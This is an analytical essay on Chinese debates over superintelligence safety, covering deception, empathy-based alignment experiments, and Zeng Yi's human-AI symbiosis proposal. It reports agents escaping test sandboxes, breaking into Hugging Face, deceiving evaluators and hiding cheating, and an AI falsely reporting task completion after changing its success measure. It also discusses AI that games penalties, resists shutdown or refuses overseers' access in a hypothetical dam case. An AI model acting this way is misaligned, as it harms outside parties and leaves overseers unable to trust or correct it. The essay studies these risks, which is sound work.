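Intelligence is enough to make a system able to deceive its overseers, because it can predict what they will believe. But the system has a motive to deceive them only if it is pursuing something that honest reporting would put at risk, such as a high score on a test it has failed. Yao's "will" is therefore too strong as a claim about all intelligent systems, but it is a reasonable forecast about systems that developers train to score well.

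By 2026 there was good evidence for the forecast. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), from China's state broadcaster 央视新闻, reports a UN scientific panel's findings that the agents opened communication between environments that should have been separate, deceived the evaluators and tried to hide their cheating, all without human instruction. Ma has seen a milder version in his own research, where an AI would report that it had finished a task and he would find on checking that it had changed the measure of success.

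Deception matters more than most other faults because it makes the evidence people would use to find other faults less reliable. Suppose engineers think there is a 10 percent chance that a system is deceptive. They run 60 tests, which an honest system always passes. If a deceptive system would fail 5 percent of the tests, 60 clean results lower their estimate to about half a percent. If it would fail only one test in a thousand, the same results lower the estimate only to 9.5 percent. The tests are then nearly worthless, though the engineers see the same results in both cases. Huang, Gao and their co-authors had raised this general problem.

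An AI system may behave differently when people are watching, so checking it requires evidence it can't fake, such as a reading of its internal workings or a record of its actions that it can't edit. Yao's worry about the lack of theoretical guarantees is also relevant, because a proof would not depend on how the system behaved under observation.

### A goal that outweighs its limits

The agents in July did not have to be aware of themselves to do all this, according to an expert interviewed by the state broadcaster. In *AI失控不代表其产生自主意识* (2026), from the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, the expert explained that the researchers had only given the model a task, and the model planned a path to it and carried out the steps. The expert called this goal-driven execution and distinguished it from self-awareness. *The HAL dilemma*, from the American think tank Brookings, makes a similar argument that the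 danger is an obedient system that does exactly what someone asked for and not what they meant, so whether it is conscious makes no practical difference.

The argument requires few assumptions, as an example with invented numbers shows. An agent faces ten problems worth 10 points each. It can solve four honestly and score 40, or break into another company's computers, take the answers and score 100. Its designers have forbidden break-ins, but they enforce the ban only by subtracting points when they detect one.

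| Penalty for a break-in | Chance of detection | Average score with a break-in | Score for honest work | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 40 | Break-in |
| 70 | 100% | 30 | 40 | Honest work |
| 70 | 50% | 65 | 40 | Break-in |
| 150 | 50% | 25 | 40 | Honest work |
| 150 | 10% | 85 | 40 | Break-in |

Breaking in raises the system's expected score whenever the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection is less than 60, the number of points that the stolen answers add. A system that maximizes its score will then break in, even without malice or any sense of itself. The last row also shows why it would hide the theft. Hiding it lowers the chance of detection, so a penalty that was large enough no longer is. If the next set of problems is worth ten times as many points, the designers have to raise the penalty tenfold to keep the same deterrent.

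Making the ban absolute, so that no number of points could justify a violation, would leave the same gap as an instruction not to touch an off switch. A ban on "breaking in" may not cover using a password that somebody left on a public page. A language model also doesn't literally add up a table like this one. The arithmetic describes what its training rewards, and training may leave it with habits that only roughly match those rewards.

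Zeng explains the July incident slightly differently. He told CCTV News that people under pressure to solve a problem sometimes use improper means, and that AI has learned from the many examples of this on the internet. In his account, nobody had calibrated the system's values well enough to rule such means out. The system meant no harm, but the way it solved the problem was unacceptable, and Zeng called this the real risk of AI. Ma puts more weight on rewards. He told Zhang that agents have no built-in values and that their behavior depends on how people design the rewards. The July incident fits both explanations, but if Zeng is right, a model could cheat because it has read about cheating, even where the scoring doesn't favor it, and fixing the rewards would not be enough.

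郑 (2026), in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, accepts that AI agents got into Hugging Face's working systems and read private data, but argues that individual violations under test conditions do not show that AI is out of control in general. Whether such violations would recur in ordinary use, and how far they would spread, is a separate question. Ma still regards AI as a tool and thinks talk of an AI doomsday is exaggerated, but he also warns that without clear safety limits, AI could evolve into powerful, unrestrained agents.

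Zheng's caution is fair, although the test conditions did not protect Hugging Face. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed another case, in which an OpenAI agent had entered a government portal for health insurance statistics without authorization in June and opened files that were not public. But people were still able to stop the July intrusion at Hugging Face. The company did not know at first who was attacking it, and driving the agents out took considerable effort.

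## Would a self-aware AI with empathy be safer or more dangerous?

Zeng Yi blamed the break-in at Hugging Face on badly calibrated values, but he doubts that people could calibrate a superintelligence from outside. He would rather it had a self and empathy, so that it treated people well of its own accord. Zhang Bo and the philosopher Zhao Tingyang, by contrast, think people should fear a machine with a self.

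### Zeng's case for a moral machine

Zeng gave his reasons in the interview that People's Daily published on 9 January 2026. He thinks a superintelligence may become self-aware. Developers now give models human values through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. Zeng expects this to fail with a superintelligence. Ideally, he said, the machine would develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism on its own rather than merely follow values and rules that people impose. He said, in China Daily's translation, that people can minimize the risks only when AI moves "from being ethically compliant to having morality".

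People who expect human feedback to fail usually argue that raters can't judge work they don't understand. If a system writes a thousand-page design for a drug trial and the raters can follow only the summary, training rewards good summaries. But Zeng's alternative has the same problem. Raters who can't tell a safe trial from a harmful one may also be unable to tell an altruistic machine from one that imitates altruism. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) answer that developers should instill empathy early, while they still control the system. This works only if the system keeps that empathy as it grows more capable.

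招, 刘 and 孔 report that at the science association's meeting in July 2026, Zeng called for an inner cognitive architecture that works together with outside norms, because scattered, single-point defenses can't cover every risk. The inner architecture would consist of self-perception, the ability to take another's perspective and the experience of empathy, from which the model would form its own moral judgments. Governance by many parties would supply the outside norms.

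So Zeng isn't asking people to give up the off switch and trust a kind machine. The difficult case is when the machine's judgment conflicts with a rule. If it must always follow the rule, its morality matters only in situations the rules don't cover, though these may be common. Letting it override the rule would make everyone's safety depend on its judgment being right.

Zeng also has motives other than safety. In *Meet the authors* (Yuxuan Zhao, Lu and Zeng, 2023), an interview with three members of his laboratory, he traces his career to a scene in Steven Spielberg's film *Artificial Intelligence* in which researchers discuss building robots that can love. His long-term goal is "conscious living AIs" at or beyond the human level. He would presumably still want to build them even if someone found a safer kind of AI that had no self.

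### The case against a machine with a self

Zhang Bo and Zeng both connect complete alignment with a self, but Zhang would rather do without complete alignment. He has warned that "subjective consciousness" in machines would be catastrophic. Logogram notes that he has also speculated that fully aligning language models with people would require giving them self-awareness (自我意识). He considers this unnecessary, because machine intelligence need not be the same as human intelligence.

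That is a sensible choice for a chatbot, which can be useful without sharing all its users' values. It is harder to defend for a machine more intelligent than people. Zhang also holds that an intelligent machine can't be completely obedient, so such a machine would be neither fully aligned nor fully under control. Zhang says people should restrict and regulate such machines, but that relies on the outside rules that Zeng expects to fail.

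Zhao Tingyang, of the Institute of Philosophy at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues in *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?* (*Journal of Dialectics of Nature*, January 2019) that the danger will come from AI's self-consciousness, not its capacity. Zhao thinks a machine becomes a challenge to humanity once it can reflect on its own system and work out how to remake it with new rules, and a greater one if it can invent a language as powerful as human language. In his view, a program that beats every chess champion is harmless because it can't ask whether to go on playing chess. Similarly, the Fudan philosopher Yang Qingfeng argued in 2025 that AI does not develop continuously, and that one of the breaks comes when it turns from a tool into an agent.

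Zhao Tingyang adds that AI would be most dangerous if it could learn human desires, emotions and values, because all hostility is based on them. Zeng holds nearly the opposite view and wants to give machines something like human feeling so that they will care about people.

He is probably right that the two are hard to separate. Love for a child can give a parent a reason to harm somebody else's child, and Zeng's group acknowledges in one paper that human empathy tends to favor relatives and members of one's own group. But "all hostilities" is an overstatement if it is meant to cover all harm. The translation system that disables its off switch to finish more pages has no human desires or grudges. Keeping human emotions out of machines might prevent a vengeful or ambitious AI, but it would not prevent conflicts over electricity or computers.

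The abstract of Zhao Tingyang's paper proposes no safeguards, but his argument implies that engineers should prevent a machine from rewriting its own basic rules and should not teach it what people want and feel. It is too late for the second safeguard, at least in its strict form, because language models learn from human writing, which is full of desires and quarrels. The ban on rewriting basic rules is still worth having, and it applies directly to recursive self-improvement.

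### What "consciousness" means in the dispute

In *人工意识* (2025), Lin Zuoquan, a computer scientist at Peking University, distinguishes awareness of oneself and one's surroundings from subjective experience, such as the particular sourness of a lemon. He describes consciousness as both together, but people usually conflate the two. He reports that the public generally believes chatbots are conscious and that experts generally don't. The two groups may disagree partly because they mean different things by consciousness.

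The dispute over safety requires a finer distinction between experience, a self-model and independent goals. A self-model is a system's representation of its own body, abilities or situation. A robot vacuum cleaner that stores its own width has a very simple self-model, but it doesn't feel or want anything.

Conscious experience matters least for safety, since a machine can be just as dangerous or just as protective without it. Wang and Ma argue in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society* that AI could be conscious. They draw on functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. If they are right, a machine built to share people's pain might suffer. That would be a serious moral objection to Zeng's program, but it would not directly affect whether people could control the result.

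Simple self-models aren't very controversial either. If Logogram reads Zhang correctly, he fears a machine that plans for goals of its own. A model of where its own arm ends doesn't make a robot do that, and it makes the robot less likely to hit someone. The risk comes from richer self-models, which could include the facts that the system is an AI, that it is being tested, and who can switch it off. That information would help it deceive the testers.

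Zeng and Zhang do disagree about independent goals. Zeng wants a machine to reach its own moral judgments, so it would sometimes act on a value that nobody had explicitly given it. This is close to what Zhang seems to fear, and Zeng has also warned that small deviations in a superintelligence's goals could end in catastrophe. A point in Zeng's favor is that a machine with no values of its own will help a criminal as readily as a doctor. Good values might lead a machine to refuse the criminal, though slightly wrong ones might lead it to refuse everyone.

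### The bodily self in Zeng's laboratory

Zeng's group has tried to build the inner architecture in stages, beginning with the body. Enmeng Lu, an engineer in the laboratory, explains in *Meet the authors* that a robot needs a representation of its own body before it can work out what harm to that body is, and that only then can it work out what harm to others means.

Psychologists use the rubber hand illusion, in which a person comes to feel that a fake hand is their own, to study the sense of owning a body. Yuxuan Zhao, Lu and Zeng (2023), in *Brain-inspired bodily self-perception model for robot rubber hand illusion*, tried a version of it on iCub, a humanoid robot. The robot first learned about its hand by moving at random and watching, without labels or corrections. Then they put a tablet between the robot's eye and its hand. The tablet showed a live but rotated picture of the hand,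 and the robot had to point at a target.

When the picture was off by 12 degrees, the robot's sense of its hand's position shifted by the full 12 degrees, which means it relied on the picture. At 30 degrees the shift was 24 degrees, and at 45 degrees there was no shift because the robot relied only on its joints. In simulation, the shift grew quickly up to about 21 degrees and then leveled off. People and macaques had shown a similar pattern in an earlier experiment by other researchers, with the change at about 20 degrees.

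This is good evidence that the model reproduces one feature of how animals locate their bodies. The researchers call it "bodily self-consciousness", but the robot has learned only to weigh two sources of information about a hand. They say the bodily self is one of five they plan to model, and the others concern agency, space and time, social life, and concepts. The group has also built a robot that passes a mirror test.

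### Agents that rescue others

The next step is theory of mind, the ability to work out what another being believes, wants or feels. In 2022 the group published a network that uses theory of mind to help other agents avoid danger. Zeng's ethics center presented it as *AI with Cognitive Empathy for Reducing Safety Risks of Others* (2022). Cognitive empathy means working out what another being feels, while affective or emotional empathy means sharing the feeling. In *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task*, Feng, Zeng and Lu (2022) gave their agents an "artificial pain", calculated from the mismatch between the body state an agent expected and what it sensed. A network modeled on mirror neurons then let an agent's own pain signal respond to signs of pain in a companion.

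In *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, Feifei Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024) make this kind of empathy compete with an agent's own task. Agent A wanders around a grid. When it runs into danger, it turns from green to red and its "negative emotion" neurons fire. Its network learns to connect the two, so the same neurons later fire when A sees Agent B turn red. A loses a point for each step and gains 10 for reaching its own goal. If it goes to a help point before its goal, B turns green, A's "negative emotion" neurons stop firing and A receives an internal reward.

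The researchers could adjust the empathy by inhibiting the emotion neurons. With the neurons firing at 95 percent, A helped in ten out of every ten rounds once training had settled. At 70 percent it helped in five to nine, at 45 percent in three to six, and at 10 percent in none. Helping was a modest sacrifice, since A could still reach its own goal afterwards by taking some extra steps.

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, based their test on an old Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. Their agent gains 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for each step. It gets nothing from the environment for a rescue and loses nothing for breaking a vat. All its consideration for others has to come from two extra terms in the reward that drives its learning. Apart from a scaling factor,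 the total is

reward = own task − α × side effects + β × empathy

where α and β are weights that the researchers choose. To calculate the empathy term, the agent keeps estimates of how valuable each situation would be under many random scoring rules. Being stuck in a vat is bad under nearly all of them, and the agent can learn this for itself, because it gets stuck if it walks into one. It then applies the same estimates to the trapped person's position. The empathy term is the average difference between what that person could achieve after the agent's action and what they could achieve if the agent did nothing. The side-effect term penalizes actions that reduce the agent's own future possibilities, such as breaking a vat.

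Tong and colleagues switched the terms on and off in four layouts with a trapped person. The table gives the share of people the agent rescued at the end of training.

| Layout | Own task only | With side-effect penalty | With empathy | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person on the direct route | 98.7% | 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Person off to one side | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| C-shaped layout | 0.3% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
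| Detour needed to spare an empty vat | 3.5% | 0% | 100% | 99.7% |

The empathy term clearly made the agent rescue people. With only the side-effect penalty, the agent was so careful about vats that it left people inside them. With only the empathy term, it broke more than 99 percent of the vats in the simplest layout when there was nobody to rescue. With both terms, it broke fewer than 1 percent of them.

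As the top left figure shows, an agent with no regard for anyone rescued 98.7 percent of the people in that layout, because the vat happened to stand on its shortcut. If it had been tested only there, it would have seemed altruistic. Tong and colleagues could reveal its indifference by moving the vat, but to do the same for a superintelligence, testers would have to think of the situations in which its real motives would not lead to good conduct.

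Feifei Zhao and colleagues also tried a game with three agents and ten snowdrifts. Every agent gains 6 points when somebody clears a drift, and the one who clears it loses 4. Fully empathic agents cleared 8.5 drifts on average. Agents using DQN, a standard learning method, cleared 4.3. With the best of the other methods, in which agents share rewards during training, they cleared 6.7.

These figures are weaker evidence of altruism than the rescues. Whoever clears a drift still gains 2 points overall, so even a selfish agent should do it if nobody else will. Yet the group's agents with no empathy cleared only 0.3 drifts and earned almost nothing, far less than the ordinary learners. Some of what looks like kindness in the empathic agents may therefore only show that empathy got a poor learner to act.

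### Does modeling a feeling produce care?

The Super Co-alignment paper from Zeng's group acknowledges that theory of mind could help an AI deceive its overseers. Understanding people's feelings does not by itself discourage harming them. A successful swindler, for example, understands fear and loneliness very well and uses that understanding to commit fraud. The case for empathy therefore depends on affective empathy, which means sharing others' feelings as well as understanding them.

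*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), by researchers outside the group, tested the difference in simple agents that had to keep their own internal state in balance and could share food with a partner. Agents that could only perceive the partner's need did not reliably share. Agents did share when the experimenters coupled the two agents' states, so that the partner's need also disturbed the agent's own balance. Agents with both kinds of empathy, perception and coupling, shared more selectively.

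The formula from the vat experiment shows why. If the designers change β from plus 10 to minus 10, the agent still knows exactly how bad it is to be stuck in a vat, but it now gains by leaving people there. If β is zero, it doesn't care either way. Its model of the trapped person is the same in all three cases, so whether it cares depends entirely on the value of β that the designers choose.

Feifei Zhao and colleagues gave altruism priority by adopting a principle, "Never remaining indifferent to others in distress", and amplifying the empathy reward accordingly. They imposed that value from outside, even if the mechanism that carries it out resembles a brain, which creates a difficulty for Zeng's contrast between rules from outside and morality from within. Still, the method has an advantage over a list of rules. Nobody told the agent in the vat experiment that rescue was good or which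 vats to break, and the same empathy reward worked in every layout.

Tong and colleagues' empathy term can still produce odd forms of care, because it measures what a person could do, regardless of what that person wants. Their agent would presumably smash a vat to free someone inside, even if that person had climbed in to hide.

Affective empathy also gives a machine a reason to end its own distress at others' suffering, which isn't quite the same as a reason to help them. On the grid, Agent A can get relief only by helping B. A more capable machine might find it easier to stop looking, sedate the person who is suffering, or change the signal it reads as suffering. In the snowdrift game, fully empathic agents cleared 6.8 drifts instead of 8.5 when they could see only a three-by-three patch around them. They couldn't choose to look away, but the result suggests that helping depends on seeing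 the distress.

An AI that shares others' feelings is also easy to exploit. Feifei Zhao and colleagues ran ten trials in which Agent B faked distress half the time. Agent A made 124 useful rescues and 63 useless ones, and reached its own goal in only four trials. When the researchers had Agent A also check whether B was really in danger, it was never fooled and reached its goal every time. They acknowledge that the deception was crude and that better deception would be harder to counter.

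Another Beijing group, Kong, Huang and colleagues, designed agents that protect themselves from exploitation by adjusting their generosity to the relationships they have learned (*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, 2024). This is reasonable among equals but would be less reassuring in a superintelligence, because people might have little to offer it in return.

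Mirroring is also limited because it works best between similar bodies. In the group's demonstration with two Nao robots, the blue robot calls out "Stop it!" when a person bends the red robot's arm. It recognized the injury from the red robot's joint signals, which the researchers fed to it, rather than by sight. It could use those signals because the two robots have the same joints. An AI in a data center has no arms and doesn't get hungry. If it learned empathy from its own experience, it might find it much easier to empathize with other machines than with people.

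Engineers could try to close that gap by giving the machine more of what people have, including pain and a body to protect. But a machine that minds being damaged also has a reason to avoid being switched off. Zhao Tingyang's worry is strongest here, because an AI might need interests of its own to care about others in the way Zeng describes, and those interests could conflict with those of the people it is supposed to protect.

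Self-knowledge would not guarantee good conduct either. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) describes models that had become misaligned and still showed awareness of their own behavior. That awareness could help engineers find out what is wrong with a model by asking it, if it answers honestly.

### From a grid to a superintelligence

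Feifei Zhao and colleagues' model has about 16,000 parameters, the numbers that a network learns. Tong and colleagues' agent has six possible actions and can see all of the seven-by-five grid it moves around. Neither agent can edit its own reward, and the researchers always know the right action. They could not count on any of these conditions with a superintelligence.

The experiments show that an agent can learn to help others without being specifically rewarded for each helpful act, which was not obvious in advance. They can't show that the helpfulness would last in a system able to rewrite its own rules or find an easier way to relieve its distress. The finding that perceiving a need doesn't make an agent help is more likely to hold at any scale, because it agrees with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

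A more informative experiment would put the empathy mechanism into a capable language model, give it ways to fake concern or avoid the sight of suffering, and test whether it still helped when helping required a sacrifice and it had no sign that anyone was watching. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their environment is not complex enough and that their mechanism does not rest on any understanding of human morality. They are considering large language models as the next step.

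## How is symbiosis between people and AI supposed to keep superintelligence safe?

Zeng Yi's group wants machines with empathy because it expects people and superintelligent AI to share one society, an arrangement it calls symbiosis (共生). The AI scientist Li Deyi (2025), in *智创未来，未来已来*, uses the word more loosely for human and machine intelligence creating things together, which leaves largely open who controls whom. Zeng's group has a more demanding arrangement in mind, in which people and AI would have duties to each other and both would change their values.

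### What each side owes the other

Zeng, Enmeng Lu and Kang Sun drafted the *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI*, which the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance published in January 2023. The *Principles* classify nearly all current AI as "machine intelligence", which processes information and is lifeless, but count AGI and superintelligence as living.

They assert this more than they argue for it. The closest they come to a reason is claiming that AI can't reach the human level in everything without some form of consciousness. Even if that is true, being conscious isn't the same as being alive, since bacteria are alive and presumably not conscious. The drafters seem to use "life" to mean something closer to moral standing. If a superintelligence weren't alive, people would owe it nothing under these principles, which would remove half of the arrangement.

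The society they imagine has at least nine forms of life. Its core consists of ordinary people, people with technically augmented minds, "digital humans" copied into computers, AGI and superintelligence. The rest are animals, plants and artificial versions of both. The main duties within the core are as follows.

| Subject | What AGI and superintelligence owe | What people owe |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Neither harm people nor stand by while they come to harm | Check and verify the AI they create |
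| Existence | Protect themselves only if this endangers nobody, and not against a lawful decision to end them for breaking the law | Leave AI as a group alive, unless coexistence poses an extreme existential risk to humanity |
| Privacy | Use no private information without explicit consent | Respect AI's privacy if it poses no "actual challenge" to human safety |
| Law | Comply with human law | Write new law for a society with several kinds of members |

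Two of the AI's duties closely resemble Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, in which a robot must protect people and may protect itself if nobody comes to harm. Asimov also required robots to obey orders, but Zeng, Lu and Sun have no such rule. Their AI must follow the law and respect people's choices, as a fellow citizen would be expected to.

The safety exception to privacy improves on Zeng's 2018 Harmonious AI Principles, but inspectors may have to look inside a system to find out whether the exception applies.

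The drafters also expect that superintelligence will probably far surpass people in empathy and altruism, since it surpasses them in every cognitive ability. This is a weak inference, because a system can get better at recognizing feelings without caring more about them. Zeng sounded less sure in 2026, when he said in the interview translated by China Daily that people hope superintelligence will be "super-altruistic", but it might turn out "super-malevolent".

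### Why existing methods seem insufficient

The principles describe a society but do not explain how to reach it. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, a 2025 paper by Zeng and 15 co-authors, is the group's attempt to explain how. It starts from the failings of two families of superalignment methods.

In scalable oversight, people use AI to help them judge work that they couldn't judge alone. They might split a long task into pieces they can check, or have two models argue opposite sides in front of a human referee. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker model trains a stronger one, and researchers hope that the stronger model will learn the intended task without copying the weaker model's mistakes. In one experiment, supervision by a model at the level of GPT-2 recovered much of the ability of the far more capable GPT-4.

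Zeng and colleagues object that the stronger model may learn to deceive a supervisor too weak to notice. They add that results from today's models may not carry over to a superintelligence, which could resist training and would have no clear motive to remain a "learner". Both objections are serious, and they apply equally to teaching a superintelligence empathy, which is why the group wants to start early.

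The group also complains that existing methods rely only on human feedback and set guidelines, so an AI never recognizes the values as its own. That isn't fair to every method on its list. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the machine starts out unsure what people want and learns it by interacting with them, which is close to the inference of human intentions that the group asks for.

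Zeng and colleagues also object that all these methods fit AI to people. They write that there is "no reasonable logic" by which AGI or superintelligence would keep to conventional human values. But there is a well-known argument for why it might. A system that pursues a goal has a reason to keep that goal, because a later version with a different goal would do less to achieve it. If engineers managed to give a superintelligence good values, this would be a reason to expect those values to last. The argument weakens the claim that superintelligence must outgrow whatever people teach it, though it doesn't make the problem easy, because bad values would be hard to remove for the same reason.

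### Oversight from outside

The group's plan has two halves. One is external oversight, in which people make the final decisions and machines do most of the checking. Automated tests put an AI through many situations to detect behavior that departs from human values. Interpretability tools then trace each departure to its cause inside the model, so that engineers can correct that fault instead of retraining the model without knowing what went wrong. People also study the values they find inside the model and adjust their supervision.

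The cycle repeats as AI becomes more capable, and systems at different stages have safeguards on several levels. Because morals also change, Zeng and colleagues want to use "progress alignment", in which an algorithm learns from the history of human morals and tries to predict how they will develop.

The group wants "inviolable red lines", but in one passage of the plan it also wants AI that can rebuild its own safety boundaries as human values evolve, which would let the AI change those lines. Having people approve every change would fit the rule that they have the last word, but the group proposes no procedure for this.

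### Morality from within

The other half, intrinsic alignment, is the sequence from a sense of self to moral judgment that the group's empathy experiments began to explore.

Zeng and colleagues take the sequence from the evolution of mammals. In their account, morality began with the care of offspring and spread to mates, kin and groups. Distress at separation and exclusion drove it, as did the pleasure of approval and company. This is a useful precedent because a parent is much stronger than an infant and protects it anyway. But natural selection produced parental care because infants carry their parents' genes. A superintelligence would share no genes with people, so engineers would have to create the attachment some other way.

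The group's second argument comes from Wang Yangming, a Chinese philosopher of around 1500. He taught that the mind in itself has neither good nor evil, that both appear with intentions, and that conscience tells them apart. Zeng and colleagues argue by analogy that untrained AI has neither, and that training on human data gives it both. Feedback from human raters is supposed to teach it the difference, but they say that knowing the difference requires understanding, understanding requires thinking, and only a being with a self can think. For the last step they cite Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". But Descartes inferred his existence from his thinking. He didn't show that a system needs a sense of self before it can think.

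### How the two halves work together

Outside controls and the AI's inner empathy and understanding are supposed to cover each other's weaknesses. Empathy should keep an AI from using its understanding of people to deceive them, and outside monitoring should catch it if it does. An AI may also follow a rule, such as one requiring it to keep people safe, without understanding what the rule is for. Inner understanding helps it recognize whether people are safe and why that matters.

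Zeng and colleagues would have an AI follow a rule even when it conflicts with the AI's conscience. They say that a machine's own standard of justice often fails to reflect what people would prefer in a moral dilemma, so supervisors have to set the priorities. Putting rules first makes sense for an AI that people can still overrule, but the group doesn't say whether this still applies at the later stage, when people and superintelligence design their values together.

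### What it means for human values to change

In the talk slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng says that aligning AI with people is relatively easy compared with aligning people with the future, because AI that can evolve adapts quickly while human minds change slowly. He wants "beneficial humans" as well as beneficial AI.

People would have to accept that they may no longer be the most intelligent members of society. Zeng and colleagues expect AGI and superintelligence to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist, and people would have to grant these and change the law to match. People should also treat other species better, because the group believes that how people live with nature and with AI will determine how a superintelligence treats them.

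The group admits that there would be "no guarantee" of harmony and says that failure on either side means failure overall. Taken literally, this makes safety harder to achieve. If AI has a 70 percent chance of turning out well and people independently have a 70 percent chance of adapting, the chance of both is only 49 percent. The plan helps only if better conduct by people makes good conduct by AI considerably more likely.

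This idea has some merit if AI is a mirror of society, as Zeng has said. But human records contain both cruelty to animals and centuries of protest against it, and nobody knows which attitude a superintelligence would adopt. Zeng and colleagues also want a superintelligence to discard human selfishness and bias, so they can't be relying on imitation alone.

Their paper reports no experiments of its own. The parts of the plan are at very different stages.

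| Part of the plan | Stage |
|---|---|
| Empathy and rescue in simple agents | Zeng's group has built small versions |
| Weaker models that supervise stronger ones | Other researchers have tried this on existing language models |
| Automated tests that explain and correct faults in values | A proposal, with no complete system |
| Safeguards that adjust as AI develops | A proposal in outline |
| Empathy that survives the growth to superintelligence | A hope |
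| Values that people and superintelligence write together | A hope; people alone wrote the 2023 draft |

### A dispute over a dam

A hypothetical case shows how the framework would settle a conflict between safety and privacy. Suppose a superintelligence runs the dams above a city. For a month it has held back water in a pattern that the engineers can't explain, and they ask to read its memory. It refuses because the memory contains private exchanges with other AI systems, which haven't consented, and the 2023 principles forbid it to share them.

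The AI's first duty is to explain itself, because the privacy clause obliges AI to communicate well enough to gain people's trust. If it tells the engineers about a crack in one of the dams and they find the crack, the dispute ends without anyone reading the AI's private information. An AI with the empathy the group hopes for would probably have told them earlier, since it would understand how people downstream feel about unexplained water levels.

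If the AI's explanation doesn't satisfy the engineers, they can invoke the exception for an actual challenge to human safety. The AI replies that there is no such challenge. Zeng, Lu and Sun didn't say who decides whether there is one, but under the 2025 plan people make the final decision and human safety is one of the fixed boundaries. The engineers therefore read the memory. If they discover a crime, a court may decide to end the system, which is not allowed to resist. If they find nothing, both sides might agree on a better rule for next time, such as having an independent inspector read only the files about the dams.

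All of this works only while the engineers can open the AI's memory whether or not it agrees. Once the AI can keep them out, they have to rely on a clause requiring both sides to reconcile their interests through empathy and altruism, which would work only if the AI already had those traits.

### Living together or being succeeded

Huang Tiejun imagined a different future in his 2015 essay on the "superbrain". He thought engineers could build a superbrain by approximating the human brain, physically or in simulation. It would run on better components than neurons, work without rest, cooperate on any scale and improve itself. According to Logogram, he hoped it would free people from their physical limits and let them merge into its "even more magnificent" evolution.

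In Zeng's society, people remain a separate party with interests of their own. The drafters say that symbiosis is achieved only if at least all nine forms of life can coexist, so the project would have failed if ordinary people died out. Huang's merger has no such condition. It might give everybody a better body and a sharper mind, or humanity might disappear after making its contribution.

The businessman Tianqiao Chen takes a position somewhere between them. According to *Humanity Must Entangle With Superintelligence to Survive, Argues Tianqiao Chen* (Zhang, 2025), he wants to embed human will, memory and moral weight in the structure of machine intelligence, so that humanity is "carried within it". This would preserve something human but would not necessarily keep any people alive.

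Zeng's own principles separate coexistence from succession less clearly than the rule about nine life forms suggests. The drafters regard digital humans as still essentially human, and they ask AI to help people become digital when they explicitly need it. Somebody who doubts that a copied mind is the same person would call this succession by consent. One can at least test for consent by asking whether people chose the change and could have refused it, but it is hard to say when anyone could refuse an evolutionary process like Huang's.

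Huang has since described AGI's mission in terms closer to coexistence. AGI would guard and extend human civilization, going into space while people watched over the Earth. He has also wondered what would be left for people to do.

### Why a stronger party would keep the bargain

Agreements between selfish parties usually last because each can help or hurt the other. Suppose that an AI and the people around it each get 10 units of energy a year from a shared supply. The AI could seize part of the human share and get 15 units that year, leaving people with nothing because the struggle destroys the rest. If people could then shut down enough of its equipment to limit it to 4 units in each later year, it would get 51 units over ten years by seizing the supply and 100 by sharing, so even an entirely selfish AI would share. If people could do nothing to stop it, it could take 15 units every year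 and get 150.

Wang and Ma draw on game theory and evolutionary theory to argue that people and AI could form a harmonious society. Their argument is plausible as long as each side has some power over the other, but it gives little reason to expect harmony with a superintelligence that needs nothing from people and fears nothing they can do. Symbiosis in nature isn't much more reassuring, since biologists also use the word for parasites and their hosts.

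Zeng's group could reply that a superintelligence with empathy wouldn't be bargaining. In the example, the AI gains 5 units a year from seizure and people lose 10, so an AI that gave their losses more than half the weight of its own gains would share even if nobody could stop it from seizing. The group also says that people, unlike the gorillas Bostrom compares them to, can shape the stronger party.

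This reply makes safety depend almost entirely on intrinsic alignment. The bargain is unnecessary if an AI already cares about people, and a far stronger AI that doesn't care has no reason to honor it. The duties towards AI might still help while neither side can easily defeat the other. An AI that expects people to delete it at the first opportunity has a reason to attack first, and a credible promise not to delete it would weaken that reason.

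### Who decides how human values should change

Suppose people want to return 10 percent of farmland to forest and a superintelligence favors 50 percent. Ten years later, both favor 45 percent. A measure of agreement would record a complete success, although people moved 35 points and the superintelligence only 5. People may have learned something, as earlier generations did about slavery, or the superintelligence may simply have talked them into it. The measure would show the same result either way.

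The 2023 principles give a partial answer: more intelligent beings must not fool less intelligent ones or take away their choices, and AI must respect people's right to decide for themselves. The 2025 plan also gives people the final decision. But a right to decide is weak protection against an AI adviser that can predict which argument will persuade each voter. People would be safer if they debated some changes without its help, especially changes that would give AI more power.

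It is also unclear which people would decide. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that values differ between cultures and over time, but they offer no way to choose among them. Progress alignment would not solve this either, because a practice could be wrong even if an algorithm correctly forecast that most people would accept it in 2060.

### How anyone would know that it had worked

Zeng and colleagues concede that it would be extremely difficult to tell whether a superintelligence had truly internalized human values, and that observing its behavior isn't enough, so they rely on interpretability and automated testing. If the AI that does the testing is weaker than the one it tests, their own objection to weak-to-strong methods applies, and someone would still have to verify a tester that was just as capable.

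Starting early is again the best available answer. Engineers could verify a system they still understand, use it to help check a slightly more capable successor, and repeat the process. An undetected error at one step could affect every later check, so people would need independent evidence along the way.

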